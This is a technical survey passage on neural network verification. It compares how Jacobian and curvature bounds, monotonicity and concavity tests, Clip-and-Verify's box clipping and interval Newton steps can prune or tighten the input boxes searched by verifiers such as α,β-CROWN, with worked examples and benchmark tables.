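Hansen's monotonicity test deletes boxes because they contain no stationary points. In the first example above, [1, 4] excludes zero, so an optimizer could delete [−1, 1] if it lay in the interior of a larger initial box. It could not do this with the interval product [−1, 4], which contains zero. In the modified example, the program can use RecurJac's [0, 5] to reduce the box to its left end, but not to delete that point as well. It can do both with the linear bounds.

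In the MNIST experiment, however, the region around the image is the whole initial region, so the absence of stationary points shows only that the score's minimum is on the boundary, where the minimum in a verification problem often lies. At the measured radius, the score's derivative has a definite sign for perhaps only one pixel. If every pixel may change by the same amount, a program could fix that pixel at one end of its range, but 783 others would remain. The program would also have to bound the derivative of the margin, not of a single score.

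Neither paper uses the result to discard boxes. For verification, Zhang and colleagues instead combine the margin at the original image with a limit on how fast it can fall, which resembles Hansen's linear method. They use a separate limit, or Lipschitz constant, for each distance because the constant is smaller close to the image. Suppose the margin is 6 and the constant is 10 up to a distance of 0.3 and 40 up to 0.5. The margin can fall by 3 over the first 0.3 and by another 3 over the next 0.075, so it stays positive up to 0.375. Using 40 for the whole distance would guarantee a positive margin only up to 0.15.

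On a four-layer MNIST network trained to resist attacks, this method proved an average safe change per pixel of 0.074 against the second most likely label, compared with 0.042 when it used Fast-Lip's Jacobian bounds.

A program that deleted boxes would have to handle kinks on the boxes' faces correctly, as with ReluVal. RecurJac treats a neuron as stable even if its input bound is exactly zero, so it would need strict inequalities. Shi and colleagues' linear method already uses them.

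### Monotonicity in an income model

Shi and colleagues did check the signs of derivatives in one experiment, but only to test whether a model behaves sensibly. They trained a four-layer network, with 512 neurons in each hidden layer, to predict whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people in the test set, they varied one feature over its full range in the data and kept the others fixed. If the derivative of the high-income output was positive over the whole range, they counted the prediction as increasing in that feature.

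| Feature | Proved increasing by RecurJac | Proved increasing by linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved a decrease for any feature. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model had learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses, but a low percentage may also mean that the bounds were too loose to prove monotonicity.

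This is the monotonicity test's condition for a box with only one free variable. The high percentage for working hours is therefore weak evidence about boxes where all features vary, because more neurons would be unstable there. The improvement over RecurJac is also small here, between three and eight percentage points.

### Evaluating the network only at corners

If every partial derivative has a definite sign on a box, the function's smallest and largest values are at two opposite corners. Mixed monotonicity extends this idea to derivatives that can change sign. Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, applies it to networks in two steps:

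1. For each input, look at the midpoint of the derivative's enclosure. If it is positive, use the input's lower end for the minimum and its upper end for the maximum. If it is negative, do the reverse.
2. Evaluate the network at the two resulting corners. For each input, widen the bounds by the input's range times the distance by which the derivative's enclosure extends past zero on the wrong side.

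In the first example, f is 1 at x = −1 and 6 at x = 1. RecurJac's enclosure [1, 4] requires no correction to these values, so the bounds are exactly [1, 6]. With the interval product [−1, 4], the derivative could be as low as −1 over a range of width 2, so the bounds widen to [−1, 8]. Ordinary interval arithmetic on the network gives [1, 8], which is tighter than [−1, 8]. The benefit of checking corners therefore depends on the Jacobian bound.

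Unlike Hansen's test, the method still gives a usable bound when a derivative narrowly fails to have a definite sign. It also works for any activation function with bounded slopes, including SiLU, which RecurJac excludes because it is not monotone.

Meyer encloses the Jacobian by multiplying interval matrices, which makes the correction large when applied to a whole network. Applying the method one layer at a time gives tighter derivative bounds but ignores how the layers depend on the same inputs. Meyer therefore applies it to every group of consecutive layers and intersects the results. On MNIST networks with two, four and six hidden layers, his bounds were at least as tight as CROWN's for 70%, 54% and 16% of 250 images. On 1,000 large random ReLU networks, they were at least as tight in only 0.1% of cases. Meyer suggests combining the method with input splitting but leaves this to future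 work because the running time grows with the square of the number of layers.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) uses the same corner rule for networks whose parameters are uncertain. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) uses monotonicity differently, applying it to a physical system controlled through a network, and can take the bounds on the network from a verifier such as CROWN.

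The networks that Fingerhut and colleagues build from two monotone parts need no Jacobian bound. For an eight-layer network, evaluating the corners took 0.21 milliseconds, CROWN took 54 and α-CROWN took 4,330. The corner bounds are poor on shallow networks, though. With two layers, they were almost six times as wide as the range found by sampling. Zonotope propagation, which carries a symmetric polytope through the layers, gave bounds within 8% of that range's width.

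None of these methods deletes boxes by the sign of a derivative. In recent descriptions, such as the one in *Closing the Loop*, branch and bound in verifiers relies on output bounds instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* takes the smallest lower bound over all sub-boxes as the certificate, and uses the sensitivity of the linear bounds to choose which input to split. Some verifier may use a deletion test like Hansen's, but such tests have not become standard.

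### The cost of a Jacobian bound

To compute a Jacobian bound, the program still has to do most of the work of bounding the output, because it must bound the inputs of every neuron before it can enclose the neurons' slopes. The Jacobian computation adds to that work.

RecurJac's running time for one margin function and a network with H layers of n neurons is proportional to n³H², by a rough count of its matrix multiplications. Fingerhut and colleagues give the same growth for CROWN. Computing a tight gradient enclosure should therefore take as long as computing a tight output bound, to within a constant factor.

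The direction of the calculation matters more. RecurJac works backwards from the output and runs once for each output, whereas a forward version runs once for each input. In Zhang and colleagues' test on a ten-layer CIFAR10 network with about 7,800 hidden neurons, the backward version took 10.5 seconds per Lipschitz constant on one processor core. Two forward versions took one hour and five hours and gave bounds that were at best slightly tighter. Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds.

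Without branching, Shi and colleagues' method took about 5 seconds for a small MNIST network and 137 seconds for the larger of two TinyImageNet networks. The time hardly changed when they doubled the width of their synthetic networks, so fixed overhead probably accounted for much of it.

Meyer's measurements allow a more direct comparison of the two kinds of bound, because he reimplemented all the methods in the same language. His method took 15, 36 and 69 seconds on the three MNIST networks, and CROWN took 0.78, 4.1 and 10 seconds. His method therefore took about 7 to 19 times as long, but these ratios overstate the time needed for a single Jacobian bound, because his method computes one for every group of layers.

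Suppose a Jacobian bound takes as long to compute as an output bound, and the verifier computes it only for boxes that the output bound fails to prove. In a search that bisects boxes, these are just under half of all boxes, so the extra time is about 50%. The test would have to eliminate more than a third of the boxes to reduce the total running time. ReluVal's endpoint rule, which used a gradient enclosure that was already available, reduced the running time by 17%. Tighter enclosures would make such a rule succeed more often, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues measured whether this would save enough time to offset the extra computation.

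## Clip-and-Verify: removing the proved part of a box

When a verifier that bisects boxes cannot prove the property on a whole box, it usually splits the box and starts again on both halves, even if the bound already proves the property on most of the box. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) removes the proved part first. Its basic step needs no derivatives and only a few arithmetic operations per input. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

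### Cutting one coordinate

CROWN and similar methods bound the margin function from below by a linear function aᵀx + c that is valid everywhere on the box. Verifiers normally use only the smallest value of this function. But wherever aᵀx + c is positive, the margin is positive too, so the program needs to keep only the points where

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c ≤ 0.

Zhou and colleagues replace the box with the smallest box around these points, a step they call relaxed clipping.

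To find the new upper end for xᵢ when aᵢ is positive, the program works out how large xᵢ can be while the inequality still holds. The other terms leave the most room when each is as small as possible, which puts xⱼ at its lower end if aⱼ is positive and at its upper end if aⱼ is negative. If S is the sum of these smallest terms, then

xᵢ ≤ (−c − S)/aᵢ.

If aᵢ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the same expression gives a new lower end. If aᵢ is zero, the interval does not change.

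Suppose the linear bound is x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 on [0, 1]², and the unproved points are those where it is at most 0. Since x₁ ≥ 0, these points satisfy 2x₂ ≤ 1, so the interval for x₂ shrinks to [0, 0.5]. This removes half of the square without a split. Since 2x₂ ≥ 0, they also satisfy x₁ ≤ 1, which changes nothing. The unproved points form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The remaining box is the smallest that contains this triangle, which fills half of it.

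Relaxed clipping uses only function values, so it works even where the function has kinks and, like the midpoint cutoff test, needs no exception for the boundary of the initial box. If the linear bound is positive on the whole box, the new upper end falls below the lower end and the program deletes the box, just as the ordinary test would. In floating-point arithmetic, a rigorous program would have to round the new ends outward, as Hansen's does. The algorithms in Zhou and colleagues' paper omit this rounding.

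One of their own examples shows how much a loose bound can remove. The network is

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) − relu(5x₁ − x₂ − 7)

with x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1], and the property is f ≥ 0. With their choice of slopes, CROWN's linear bound is (78 − 7x₁ − 121x₂)/18. Its minimum is about −3.17, far from a proof, yet clipping raises the lower end of x₂ from −2 to about 0.53 and removes 84% of the box. Further splitting could never remove the rest, because the property is false: at (2, 1), f is 1 − 2 = −1. Zhou and colleagues follow only the case in which the first neuron is inactive, where the property does hold.

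### When a side can shrink

Suppose the linear bound has a minimum of −d on the box. As xᵢ moves away from the end where the bound is lowest, the bound rises by |aᵢ| per unit, so it reaches zero after a distance of d/|aᵢ|. Clipping shortens the interval for xᵢ to this width if it was wider. In the example, d is 1, so x₂ keeps a width of ½ and x₁ keeps its full width of 1. Schweidtmann and Mitsos's solver shrinks boxes by the same formula, with the gap between the cutoff value and the lower bound in place of d.

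Relaxed clipping removes part of a box only if changing a single input can raise the linear bound from its minimum to zero. This is often possible with five inputs but rarely with hundreds. If 784 pixels contribute equally to the bound's range, clipping removes something only when the minimum is below zero by less than 1/784 of that range. The verifier has then almost proved the property on the whole box. Relaxed clipping therefore suits networks with few inputs, as input bisection does.

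### Splitting before clipping

The program can clip a box before or after splitting it, and Zhou and colleagues found it better to split first. The program then clips each half separately, using the parent's linear bound. In the example, suppose it halves the range of x₁. In the right half, x₁ is at least 0.5, so x₂ can be at most 0.25, while in the left half x₂ can be at most 0.5. Together the two clipped boxes cover 37.5% of the square, whereas clipping first would leave 50%.

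Clipping with the same inequality a second time removes nothing more, because each cut depends on the interval ends where the other terms are smallest, and clipping with that inequality never moves those ends. With several inequalities, repetition and order can matter. Suppose unproved points must also satisfy x₁ ≤ x₂. If the program first uses x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1 to reduce x₂ to [0, 0.5], it can then use x₁ ≤ x₂ to reduce x₁ to [0, 0.5]. If it applies both inequalities to the original square at once, x₁ keeps its full interval. Zhou and colleagues' main version applies all inequalities at once because this runs well on a GPU, but they also give a sequential version.

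When a property has several conditions, how the program clips depends on how they combine. If at least one margin must be positive at each point, a violation makes all of them nonpositive, so the program can apply all the inequalities together. If every margin must be positive, a single nonpositive margin is a violation, so the program must clip for each condition separately.

Zhou and colleagues describe joint clipping for conditions connected by "and". Taken literally, this would be unsound. Suppose x − 0.2 and 0.8 − x must both be positive on [0, 1]. The first condition is unproved where x ≤ 0.2, and the second where x ≥ 0.8. No point lies in both regions, so joint clipping would delete the whole interval, although the property fails near both ends. The error may be only in the description.

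### Comparison with Hansen's linear method

Relaxed clipping solves the same kind of inequality as Hansen's linear method, also one coordinate at a time. It uses zero as the cutoff value and a fixed coefficient in place of each derivative interval. The constant c compensates for the fixed coefficients by lowering the linear function until it lies below the margin everywhere on the box.

Linear bounds with fixed coefficients can remove more of a box than bounds with interval coefficients. In the earlier example of |x| on [−1, 2] with a threshold of 0.5, the linear method deleted every x above 0.5 when it used slope intervals, but only those between 0.5 and 1.5 when it used derivative intervals. A verifier can write |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x) and bound the first term from below by x and the second by 0. This gives |x| ≥ x, so clipping also removes every x above 0.5.

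For the margin 1 − |x| on [−2, 2], Hansen's linear method deletes more than clipping does. The verifier uses upper bounds on both neurons, (x + 2)/2 and (2 − x)/2, which add up to 2. The linear lower bound on the margin is therefore the constant −1, and clipping removes nothing. Hansen's method starts from the exact value 1 at the centre, where the margin can fall by at most 1 per unit, and deletes everything between −1 and 1. Clipping can only trim the ends of an interval, because a linear function that is positive on part of an interval is positive at at least one end. Hansen's method can also remove the middle, which leaves two pieces to handle.

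In Hansen's method, lowering the cutoff value can enlarge the cuts on all the remaining boxes. A verifier has a fixed threshold, so it can enlarge a cut only by improving the linear bound on the box being cut.

The method in *Clip-and-Verify* resembles Hansen's, but no citation connects the two, since none of the paper's 79 references is a work on interval optimization. Zhou and colleagues say that relaxed clipping generalizes Contract-Simple, a step published by Bak and colleagues in 2020 that uses one inequality on the output to shrink a zonotope. They also use the term "box-consistency constraints", which resembles a standard term in interval constraint solving, but give no source for it.

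### A Newton step on the margin

An interval Newton step on the single equation "margin = 0" gives the same kind of cut. For x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 = 0, the program solves for x₂ and puts in the interval for x₁:

x₂ = (1 − [0, 1])/2 = [0, 0.5].

Solving for x₁ gives 1 − 2[0, 0.5] = [0, 1], so the result is the box that clipping produced.

The same holds for any linear function m(x) = aᵀx + c. If x̂ is the centre of the box and Yⱼ the interval for coordinate j, the Newton step computes

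yᵢ = x̂ᵢ − [m(x̂) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(Yⱼ − x̂ⱼ)]/aᵢ.

The smallest value of the square bracket is aᵢx̂ᵢ + c + S, so for positive aᵢ the upper end of yᵢ is (−c − S)/aᵢ, the same as in relaxed clipping. It therefore makes sense that De Weerdt and colleagues call their own contraction a "Newton step".

The Newton step and clipping can differ at the other end of the interval. For the margin x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5 on [0, 1]², the Newton step narrows x₂ to [0.25, 0.75], while clipping narrows it to [0, 0.75]. The Newton step keeps only values of x₂ for which the margin could be zero, so it removes those below 0.25, where the margin is always negative. Those points violate the property, so a verifier that has to report violations must keep them. It can do this by solving margin = s for every s ≤ 0, instead of only for s = 0.

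A verifier that only has to decide whether the property holds could use interval Newton's smaller box, but this would not speed up any proof. It could use the box because the margin is continuous, so if the margin is positive at one point and never zero in the initial box, it is positive throughout. Proofs would be no faster because the extra cut removes only points where an upper bound on the margin is negative, and there are no such points if the property holds.

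Hansen's Newton step solves for points where the gradient is zero, which gives n equations in n unknowns and can shrink a box towards a single point. A single equation in several unknowns usually has a surface of solutions, and the box must still contain the part of that surface that was inside it before shrinking.

### Tighter bounds inside the network

A smaller input box also tightens the bounds on the neurons inside the network. Zhou and colleagues keep each neuron's linear bounds and evaluate them on the smaller box instead of running a full new pass. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per box, whereas a new pass could take 10 seconds.

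Clip-and-Verify's other step, complete clipping, bounds a neuron's input over only the unproved points, without enclosing them in a box. Suppose a neuron's input is x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 and the unproved points satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1, as in the first example. The input can reach 0.8 on the full square and 0.3 on the clipped box, so the neuron is unstable on both. On the triangle of unproved points, the input is at most −0.2, so the neuron is inactive there.

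The program can find this bound without looking at the triangle. On the unproved points, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 is never positive, so subtracting a nonnegative multiple of it from the neuron's input can't lower that input. With a multiple of 1, the result is

(x₁ + x₂ − 1.2) − (x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) = −x₂ − 0.2,

which is at most −0.2 on the whole square. GEAR handles constraints in the same way.

The best multiple is always zero or a value that makes one of the coefficients zero, here ½ or 1. The program can therefore sort these values and pick the best. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiple at a time, which gives a valid bound, though perhaps not the tightest one. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was about as accurate.

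Bounds from complete clipping may be wrong at points where the verifier has already proved the property. This does no harm, because the verifier needs the bounds only at the remaining points.

Both steps also work after a neuron split. In Zhou and colleagues' example network, setting the first neuron to inactive adds the constraint x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping uses this constraint to shrink the input box to [−1, 1] × [5/7, 1], where the second neuron is also inactive. For neurons in deeper layers, the program gets such an inequality from a linear bound on the neuron's input.

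### Fewer boxes and shorter runs

Zhou and colleagues tested input bisection on three VNN-COMP benchmarks: ACAS Xu, lsnc (neural controllers with a stability requirement) and nn4sys (networks for computer systems). The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties that each version proved. In the table, complete clipping includes the other steps.

| Version of α,β-CROWN | lsnc | ACAS Xu | nn4sys |
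|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million, 115 s | 7.15 million, 281 s | 4.44 million, 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million, 99 s | 3.12 million, 151 s | 2.69 million, 1,194 s |
| Relaxed clipping after the split | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.53 million, 169 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Relaxed clipping after the split removed 48% to 64% of the subproblems and saved 15% to 46% of the time. It can save time even if it removes few boxes, because it uses a linear bound that the verifier has already computed, whereas some tests need a separate Jacobian bound.

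Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on lsnc, but each remaining one took about 20 times as long on average, so the total time fell by only 27%. On nn4sys, adding complete clipping removed another 7% of the subproblems but made the run 2.4 times as long.

The times may not be fully comparable. Zhou and colleagues mark the row for unclipped α,β-CROWN with a symbol that elsewhere in their paper denotes results from the 2024 competition report, so those runs may have used a different machine. The subproblem counts are probably more reliable. Clipping hardly changed the number of properties proved on these benchmarks. All versions proved 40 on lsnc and 194 on nn4sys, and clipping raised the number on ACAS Xu from 138 to 139, which the verifier nnenum had also reached.

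On harder problems, clipping did determine whether the verifier finished. In one test, the verifier had to prove that a neural controller keeps a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor stable. Without clipping, it had not finished after three days. It took 58 hours and 2.63 billion subproblems with relaxed clipping, and 22 hours and 1.11 billion subproblems with complete clipping. For a larger region, the verifier finished within three days only with complete clipping, taking 29 hours.

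These stability properties need to hold only inside a level set, the region where a certain function of the state stays below a threshold. Each point must therefore lie outside the level set or satisfy the stability condition. This is the "or" case, so joint clipping is sound and the program can remove a point for either reason.

Complete clipping also increased the number of properties proved with neuron splitting on image networks, from 119 to 126 on CIFAR100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. The baseline is β-CROWN, the version of the verifier without complete clipping.

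### Cuts along a neuron's boundary

Relaxed clipping can remove a proved region only if the region spans the whole box in every direction except the one being clipped. Hjort and Rezine give the example of the network relu(x) + relu(y − x), which computes the larger of x and y on [0, 1]². The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. A standard linear lower bound on the margin, which is 1 minus the output, is (1 − x − y)/2. This bound proves the property below the diagonal x + y = 1, but the smallest box around the other half of the square is the square itself, so clipping removes nothing.

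Bisection does not solve the problem either. Hjort and Rezine show that with these linear bounds, the upper bound on the output stays above 1 in the box at the corner (1, 1), however small that box is. Clipping does not help there because the corner boxes are scaled copies of the original problem. The difficulty arises because the output reaches the limit exactly.

Their program, DCut, cuts along y = x instead. The network is linear on each side of this line, outputting y on one side and x on the other, and two subproblems complete the proof. In general, DCut picks an unstable neuron and uses linear bounds on its input to divide the region into up to three pieces, on which the neuron is active, inactive or still undecided. It then rotates the coordinate system so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and uses linear programming to find a box around each piece in the new coordinates.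 This shrinks the search region as clipping does, but takes much more computation. DCut also records which neurons it has already found to be stable, and it needs this record to complete the proof in the example.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu benchmark. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of cases. It proved the property with 64 final subproblems on one network, where ReluVal needed 33,000, and with 17,532 on another, where ReluVal needed 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the linear programs. It still finished in under ten seconds in 90.62% of cases.

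Some of the reduction in subproblems may come from tighter bounds rather than from the cuts. DCut is built on ReluVal but uses Neurify's linear bounds for unstable neurons, which are tighter than ReluVal's. Running DCut's bounds with ordinary bisection would separate the two effects, but Hjort and Rezine do not report such a run.

### Boxes in feedback systems

*Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, verifies systems in which a network repeatedly controls a physical process. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, applies ordinary branch and bound to boxes of starting states and, despite its name, has no step like relaxed clipping.

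But CLIPPER can split more than the initial box: it can also divide the range of a state variable at a later time, such as a vehicle's speed after 15 steps. From that time on, the controller and the physical equations receive a smaller range of states in each half, which tightens their bounds. The paper compares this with splitting only the initial box, with 96 subproblems allowed in each case. On a model of a car, splitting later states reduced the volume of the final enclosure from 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ but raised the time from 86 to 108 seconds. On a model of a rotating rigid body, the volume fell by 40% and the time rose by 15%.

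The algorithm can also split neurons, but it never did so on the standard benchmark suite, where it solved ten of the 12 problems. Most of the overestimation came from the physical equations. In the car model, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable on the first pass.

When the published algorithm splits at a later time, both halves keep the parent's initial box. Relaxed clipping could remove from each half's box the starting states that cannot reach that half. CLIPPER already computes linear bounds on later states in terms of the starting state, so a limit on a later speed implies a linear inequality on the initial box, which clipping could use.

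## Concavity and interval Newton on neural networks

Clip-and-Verify and the monotonicity tests need at most first-order bounds. Hansen's concavity test and interval Newton step also need enclosures of second derivatives, so they apply directly only to networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, the sigmoid or softplus.

### Second derivatives of a smooth network

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output,

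f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢσ(zᵢ), where zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ.

Its second derivative with respect to the input xⱼ is

∂²f/∂xⱼ² = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ²σ″(zᵢ).

Only σ″(zᵢ) varies over a box, so the program bounds each neuron's input zᵢ, encloses σ″ on that interval, and adds up the terms. For tanh, σ″(z) = −2 tanh z · (1 − tanh² z), which has the opposite sign to z and is at most about 0.77 in absolute value.

An example is the two-neuron hump from earlier, f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1), which peaks at 0. If f is a margin function, the verifier looks for its minimum. On [−0.5, 0.5], the first neuron's input lies in [0.5, 1.5] and its second derivative in [−0.770, −0.327]. The second neuron's input lies in [−1.5, −0.5] and its second derivative in [0.327, 0.770]. Subtracting gives f″ ∈ [−1.54, −0.65]. Because f″ is negative throughout the box, the concavity test can discard the interior. The monotonicity test cannot, because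 the slope at 0 is zero.

In deeper networks, the second derivative also depends on first derivatives. If f(x) = g(h(x)), then f″ = g″(h)·h′² + g′(h)·h″. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) applies this rule backwards through the layers with interval matrices. It starts with a zero Hessian at the output. At each layer, it multiplies the current Hessian enclosure on both sides by the neurons' slopes and the weights, then adds a term for the layer's own curvature.

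They prove that the enclosure's width shrinks to zero with the box. A concavity test based on the enclosure would therefore detect any point where a diagonal second derivative is negative, once the box around that point is small enough. Gründler and colleagues instead use the enclosures to compute guaranteed bounds on integrals of a network and its derivatives. These bounds show how well a network solves a differential equation. Their method must add up contributions from every box, so deleting boxes would serve no purpose.

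An older formula can preserve the sign of the curvature better. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, write the Hessian as a sum over all hidden neurons. Neuron k contributes

Fₖσ″(zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂xⱼ)²

to the j-th diagonal entry, where Fₖ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the neuron's output. The square cannot be negative, so a neuron with Fₖσ″(zₖ) ≤ 0 on the whole box can only lower the second derivative.

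Suppose two first-layer neurons have input weight 1 and slopes in [0.5, 1], and a second-layer neuron receives the difference of their outputs and has Fσ″ in [−1, −0.5]. The derivative of the second-layer neuron's input is in [−0.5, 0.5] and the square of this derivative is in [0, 0.25], so the neuron contributes between −0.25 and 0. The backward matrix product, multiplied out from left to right, bounds the same contribution by [−1.5, 1.5] because it treats repeated factors as independent.

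### Using curvature to make the problem convex

Singla and Feizi use curvature bounds to turn the search for the lowest margin into a convex problem, which an ordinary local optimizer can solve globally without deleting boxes.

Suppose all eigenvalues of the margin function's Hessian are at least m, where m is negative, and the inputs lie within distance ρ of a point x₀. Singla and Feizi add the term

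(η/2)(‖x − x₀‖² − ρ²)

to the margin. This term is never positive inside the ball, so the sum lies below the margin there. If η ≥ −m, the added curvature outweighs any negative curvature of the network and the sum is convex. Its minimum is then a valid lower bound on the margin. If that minimum lies exactly at distance ρ from x₀, the added term is zero there and the bound is exact.

For the hump on [−0.5, 0.5], m is −1.54. The convex sum has a minimum of about 1.331, at x = 0. Interval arithmetic on the network gives a lower bound of only 0.924. The true minimum is 1.367, at both ends of the box. The concavity test finds it exactly because it leaves only the two ends to evaluate.

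Singla and Feizi use a similar construction to find the smallest change to an image that alters its label. The table compares the average distance within which their method and CROWN could guarantee the label of MNIST images. The networks have sigmoid neurons, and "penalty" means that training penalised large curvature.

| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 0.284 | 0.485 |
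| 3 | Standard | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 4 | Standard | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 2 | With penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | With penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | With penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

With standard training, the curvature method is better than CROWN only for two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi bound the curvature by multiplying norms of the weight matrices, and this bound becomes very loose with depth. Penalising the bound during training keeps it small. On the two-layer network, a stronger penalty also raised the share of images with a provably exact answer from 2% to 44%.

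These bounds on deeper networks could not be used to delete a box, however small they were, because deletion requires knowing the sign of the curvature. They limit the absolute value of the eigenvalues to at most a constant K, so the enclosure is [−K, K], which always contains zero. They are enough to make a problem convex, which requires only a limit on how negative the curvature can get.

Finding the sign of the second derivative requires bounds for a particular box. Singla and Feizi used local bounds to raise the average guaranteed distance on their standard two-layer network from 0.501 to 0.585, but their simple local version gave no significant improvement on deeper networks. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) instead propagates a curvature bound from layer to layer, but this too is an upper limit on the size of the second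 derivative, so it does not give the sign.

### Curvature in output bounds

More recent work uses second derivatives to tighten output bounds during input bisection. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, compute three bounds on each region and keep the best:

- The first starts from the function value at the centre and limits how steeply the function can change.
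- The second also uses the exact gradient at the centre and limits the curvature.
- The third also uses the exact Hessian at the centre and limits how fast the Hessian can change.

The Hessian is most useful on small boxes. On [−0.1, 0.1], the hump's minimum is 1.5168, the second bound is 1.5155 and the third is 1.5161. On [−0.5, 0.5], the third bound is 1.280, below the second bound of 1.331, because the third bound's error grows with the cube of the distance from the centre. Entesari and Fazlyab give a sufficient condition for the Hessian to improve the bound, which this example meets only up to a half-width of 0.195.

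The quantities in the third bound would also be enough for a concavity test. The hump's second derivative is −1.28 at the centre and changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, so it stays negative within a distance of 0.32. The test based on the Hessian at the centre is therefore valid, but in this example it is weaker than interval evaluation of the two neurons, which proves the second derivative negative on every box [−r, r] with r below 1.

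### ReLU networks and the corners of a box

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero inside each piece, so the concavity test never applies. The network curves only at its kinks, where the slope jumps, but a program can still use the signs of these jumps. The following test does not come from a published source.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each neuron that is inactive on a given box contributes zero there, and each active neuron contributes an affine function. An unstable neuron with output weight v contributes v·relu(z), which is concave if v ≤ 0. If v ≤ 0 for every unstable neuron, the whole function is concave on the box. Every point of the box is a weighted average of the corners, and a concave function's value at that point is at least the same weighted average of its values at the corners, so its minimum over the box is at a corner.

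For

2 − relu(x) − relu(−x) on [−1, 1],

interval arithmetic gives 2 − [0, 1] − [0, 1], so its lower bound is 0. Both neurons are unstable and have output weight −1, so the function is concave. Its value at both ends is 1, so the true minimum is 1.

CROWN-style linear bounds also give 1 here, as they did for Bunel and colleagues' example. With two inputs, the corner test can do better. Take

4 − relu(x + y) − relu(x − y) on [−1, 1]².

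Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0. The linear upper bounds on the two neurons are (x + y + 2)/2 and (x − y + 2)/2, so the function is at least 2 − x, which is at least 1. The values at the four corners are 2, 2, 4 and 4, so the minimum is 2.

The argument extends to deeper networks if the backward pass that encloses the gradient shows that the network output's derivative with respect to each unstable neuron's output is never positive. Then, along any line through the box, the function's slope never increases at a kink. ReluVal already computes these derivatives, so checking their signs takes almost no extra time.

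The test has two main limitations. First, if output weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, a box with ten unstable neurons has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. Second, a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners to check, which is 32 for ACAS but far too many for an image. Finding the corner where a concave function is lowest is NP-hard in general. A monotonicity test can reduce the number of corners, because if the function's derivative with respect to an input has a definite sign, only one end of that input's range needs checking.

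A version for a single input is closer to Hansen's test. If no unstable neuron with a positive output weight depends on xⱼ, the function is concave along xⱼ, and the program can keep only the two faces where xⱼ is at an endpoint of its interval. But in a fully connected network, almost every neuron depends on every input.

The program must evaluate the corners even if they are inside the initial box. For example, adding 2relu(x − 1) + 2relu(−x − 1) to 2 − |x| changes nothing on [−1, 1], but makes the function rise outside it. The minimum over [−2, 2] is then at −1 and 1, the corners of the smaller box [−1, 1].

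In related work, Gründler and colleagues prove that a ReLU network is affine on a box if the same neurons are active at every corner, which lets them integrate the network exactly. A verifier could then take the network's lowest value at the corners as its exact minimum over the box. Their check never misclassifies a stable neuron as unstable, as interval bounds on each neuron's input can, but it requires evaluating the network at all 2ⁿ corners.

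### Interval Newton near a kink

Interval Newton has trouble even with smooth functions that closely resemble ReLU networks. For example, |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) becomes smooth if we replace relu(z) with the softplus function ln(1 + e²ᵏᶻ)/(2k), which approaches relu as k grows. The resulting network has derivative tanh(kx), second derivative k(1 − tanh²(kx)), and a single stationary point, its minimum at 0.

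Suppose the program starts with the box [−0.5, 1], whose centre is 0.25. For k = 1, the derivative at the centre is 0.2449 and the second derivative lies in [0.42, 1]. The Newton step gives

0.25 − 0.2449/[0.42, 1] ≈ [−0.333, 0.005].

For k = 10, the derivative at the centre is 0.9866, but the second derivative ranges from 8 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 1 to 10 at x = 0. Dividing by the smaller value gives a lower end of about minus twelve million, so the lower end of the box stays at −0.5. Dividing by 10 gives an upper end of 0.151, so the program can shrink the box only to [−0.5, 0.151].

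| Newton steps | Box for k = 1 | Box for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |
| 1 | [−0.333, 0.005] | [−0.5, 0.151] |
| 2 | [−0.0015, 0.0051] | [−0.080, 0.151] |
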